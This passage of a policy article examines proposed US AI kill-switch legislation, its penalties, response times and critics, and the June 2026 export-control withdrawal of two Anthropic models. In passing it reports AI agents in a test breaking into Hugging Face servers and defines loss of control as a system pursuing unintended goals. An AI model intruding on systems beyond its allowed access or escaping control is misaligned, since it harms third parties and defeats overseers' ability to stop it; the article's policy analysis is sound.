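- The system escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

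The company would carry out the order, because the government would have no switch of its own. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

Breaking the general requirements could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for disobeying an order would be nearly 15 times its daily income. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily income. The richest developers could afford to disobey for a while if they thought an order was badly mistaken.

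The bill therefore requires the power to stop a system but not an automatic trigger. Company staff could still stop their own system at any time, and the secretary could also order a stop, though probably slowly. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face took three days. An order would still be useful against a danger that lasted for weeks, or against a company that refused to stop. The text also doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly, although CISA's rules might. Without regular tests, a company could wrongly believe that its switch works, as the builders of the Goodwood drone probably did.

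The bill might not have applied to the incident that inspired it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Anadolu Agency noted that OpenAI's agents had been taking part in a test. A government lawyer could reply that the break-in happened on another company's working servers. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not made available to anyone, so the bill might not have covered OpenAI for it. Even so, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems the incident caused.

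### Leaving the decision with companies

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

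The advantage of Kennedy's approach is that the company knows its system best and can act fastest. But OpenAI already had the power to stop its tests on 27 June, so a law requiring it to have that power would have changed nothing. Lieu and Moran's bill would not have helped that day either, because no official knew about the alert. A rule about when staff must stop a test would have been more useful than either.

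Neither approach has become law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed Lieu and Moran's bill as still in committee at the end of August. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Representative Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

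In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a kill switch. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

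The developers' position on the federal bills is less clear. Lieu's office listed no AI developer among the bill's supporters. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained to the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Lieu's office reproduced his remarks, but they do not amount to an endorsement of the bill. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, American technology companies want a law with objective and transparent rules for using kill switches. They may prefer such a law to the export controls the government used against Anthropic in June.

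### Who decides, and what stops

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials are very unlikely to be able to stop a cyberattack quickly with such a law and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum requirements and stop competing to be safer. He warns that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems.

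His doubt about speed is well founded, but his comparison with commercial drones is weaker. He says the United States held drones back with years of approvals while China came to dominate the market, but the bill would not require a company to get approval before releasing a model. Allies of the bill's sponsors also expect the opposite effect on competition. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers that others can't. Neither man offers evidence of how customers choose.

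Thierer's concern about misuse is harder to answer. He sees a threat to free speech, because a government that could switch off a widely used source of information might be tempted to do so for political reasons. As safeguards, the bill requires an order to be proportionate, requires the secretary to report it to Congress and allows a court to review it. But a company that appealed to the secretary after two days might wait another five for an answer, with its service off throughout.

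Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Under Lieu and Moran's text, the secretary gives the order and the company carries it out, but the text is much vaguer about when. The secretary could in principle declare a loss of control over a shopping assistant that kept recommending expensive products, because it might be "pursuing" a goal its operator never intended. The three people in Modgil's study could not agree on when to interrupt a single agent, so officials and companies may well disagree about when a shutdown is justified.

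The more services share a model, the more a shutdown order would cut off. If a hospital and a fraudster use the same model, stopping it altogether cuts off both. Suspending only the fraudster's account would do much less harm, and the bill allows for that, provided the company can tell which account is the problem. An order to the developer would not be enough to stop copies outside its control.

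Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Most of those voters would never have to run a business through a shutdown, so the poll is weak evidence of whether companies that depend on these models would accept one.

### Two models withdrawn in June

Those companies saw an early example in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from everyone because of the US order barring foreign nationals from using them. The Commerce Department had issued the order on 12 June under export control law. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month,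 and Anthropic restored the models.

Users in Britain lost access without warning, and the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode revealed an enormous power to shut down AI, with no coherent legal standard for using it. Lieu and Moran cite the episode as a reason to replace an awkward use of export law with a process designed for the purpose. Their bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because the company did not know which accounts belonged to foreigners.

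Published accounts describe what users stood to lose but don't measure their actual losses. The Mondaq article gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The practice could probably manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Its contract with Anthropic would be little help, since the standard terms let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits and also exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in Britain would not help either, because the developer could still shut it down remotely.

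Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, says small companies are more exposed than large ones because they are more likely to depend on a single model. Many customers also can't reliably stop their own agents. In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from a worrying result, but even a much lower figure would mean many companies rely on the developer both to keep an agent running and to stop it.

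The usual advice to these customers is to keep a second provider or an older model ready. A backup makes a shutdown easier to accept because the accountants can keep working, perhaps more slowly. But it weakens the shutdown if the second model is just as dangerous and the order doesn't reach it. A British firm that loses an American model might switch to one it can download and run itself because nobody else can turn it off. An older, less capable version from the same developer would keep the firm working without defeating the purpose of the order, and the developer could have one ready before an emergency.
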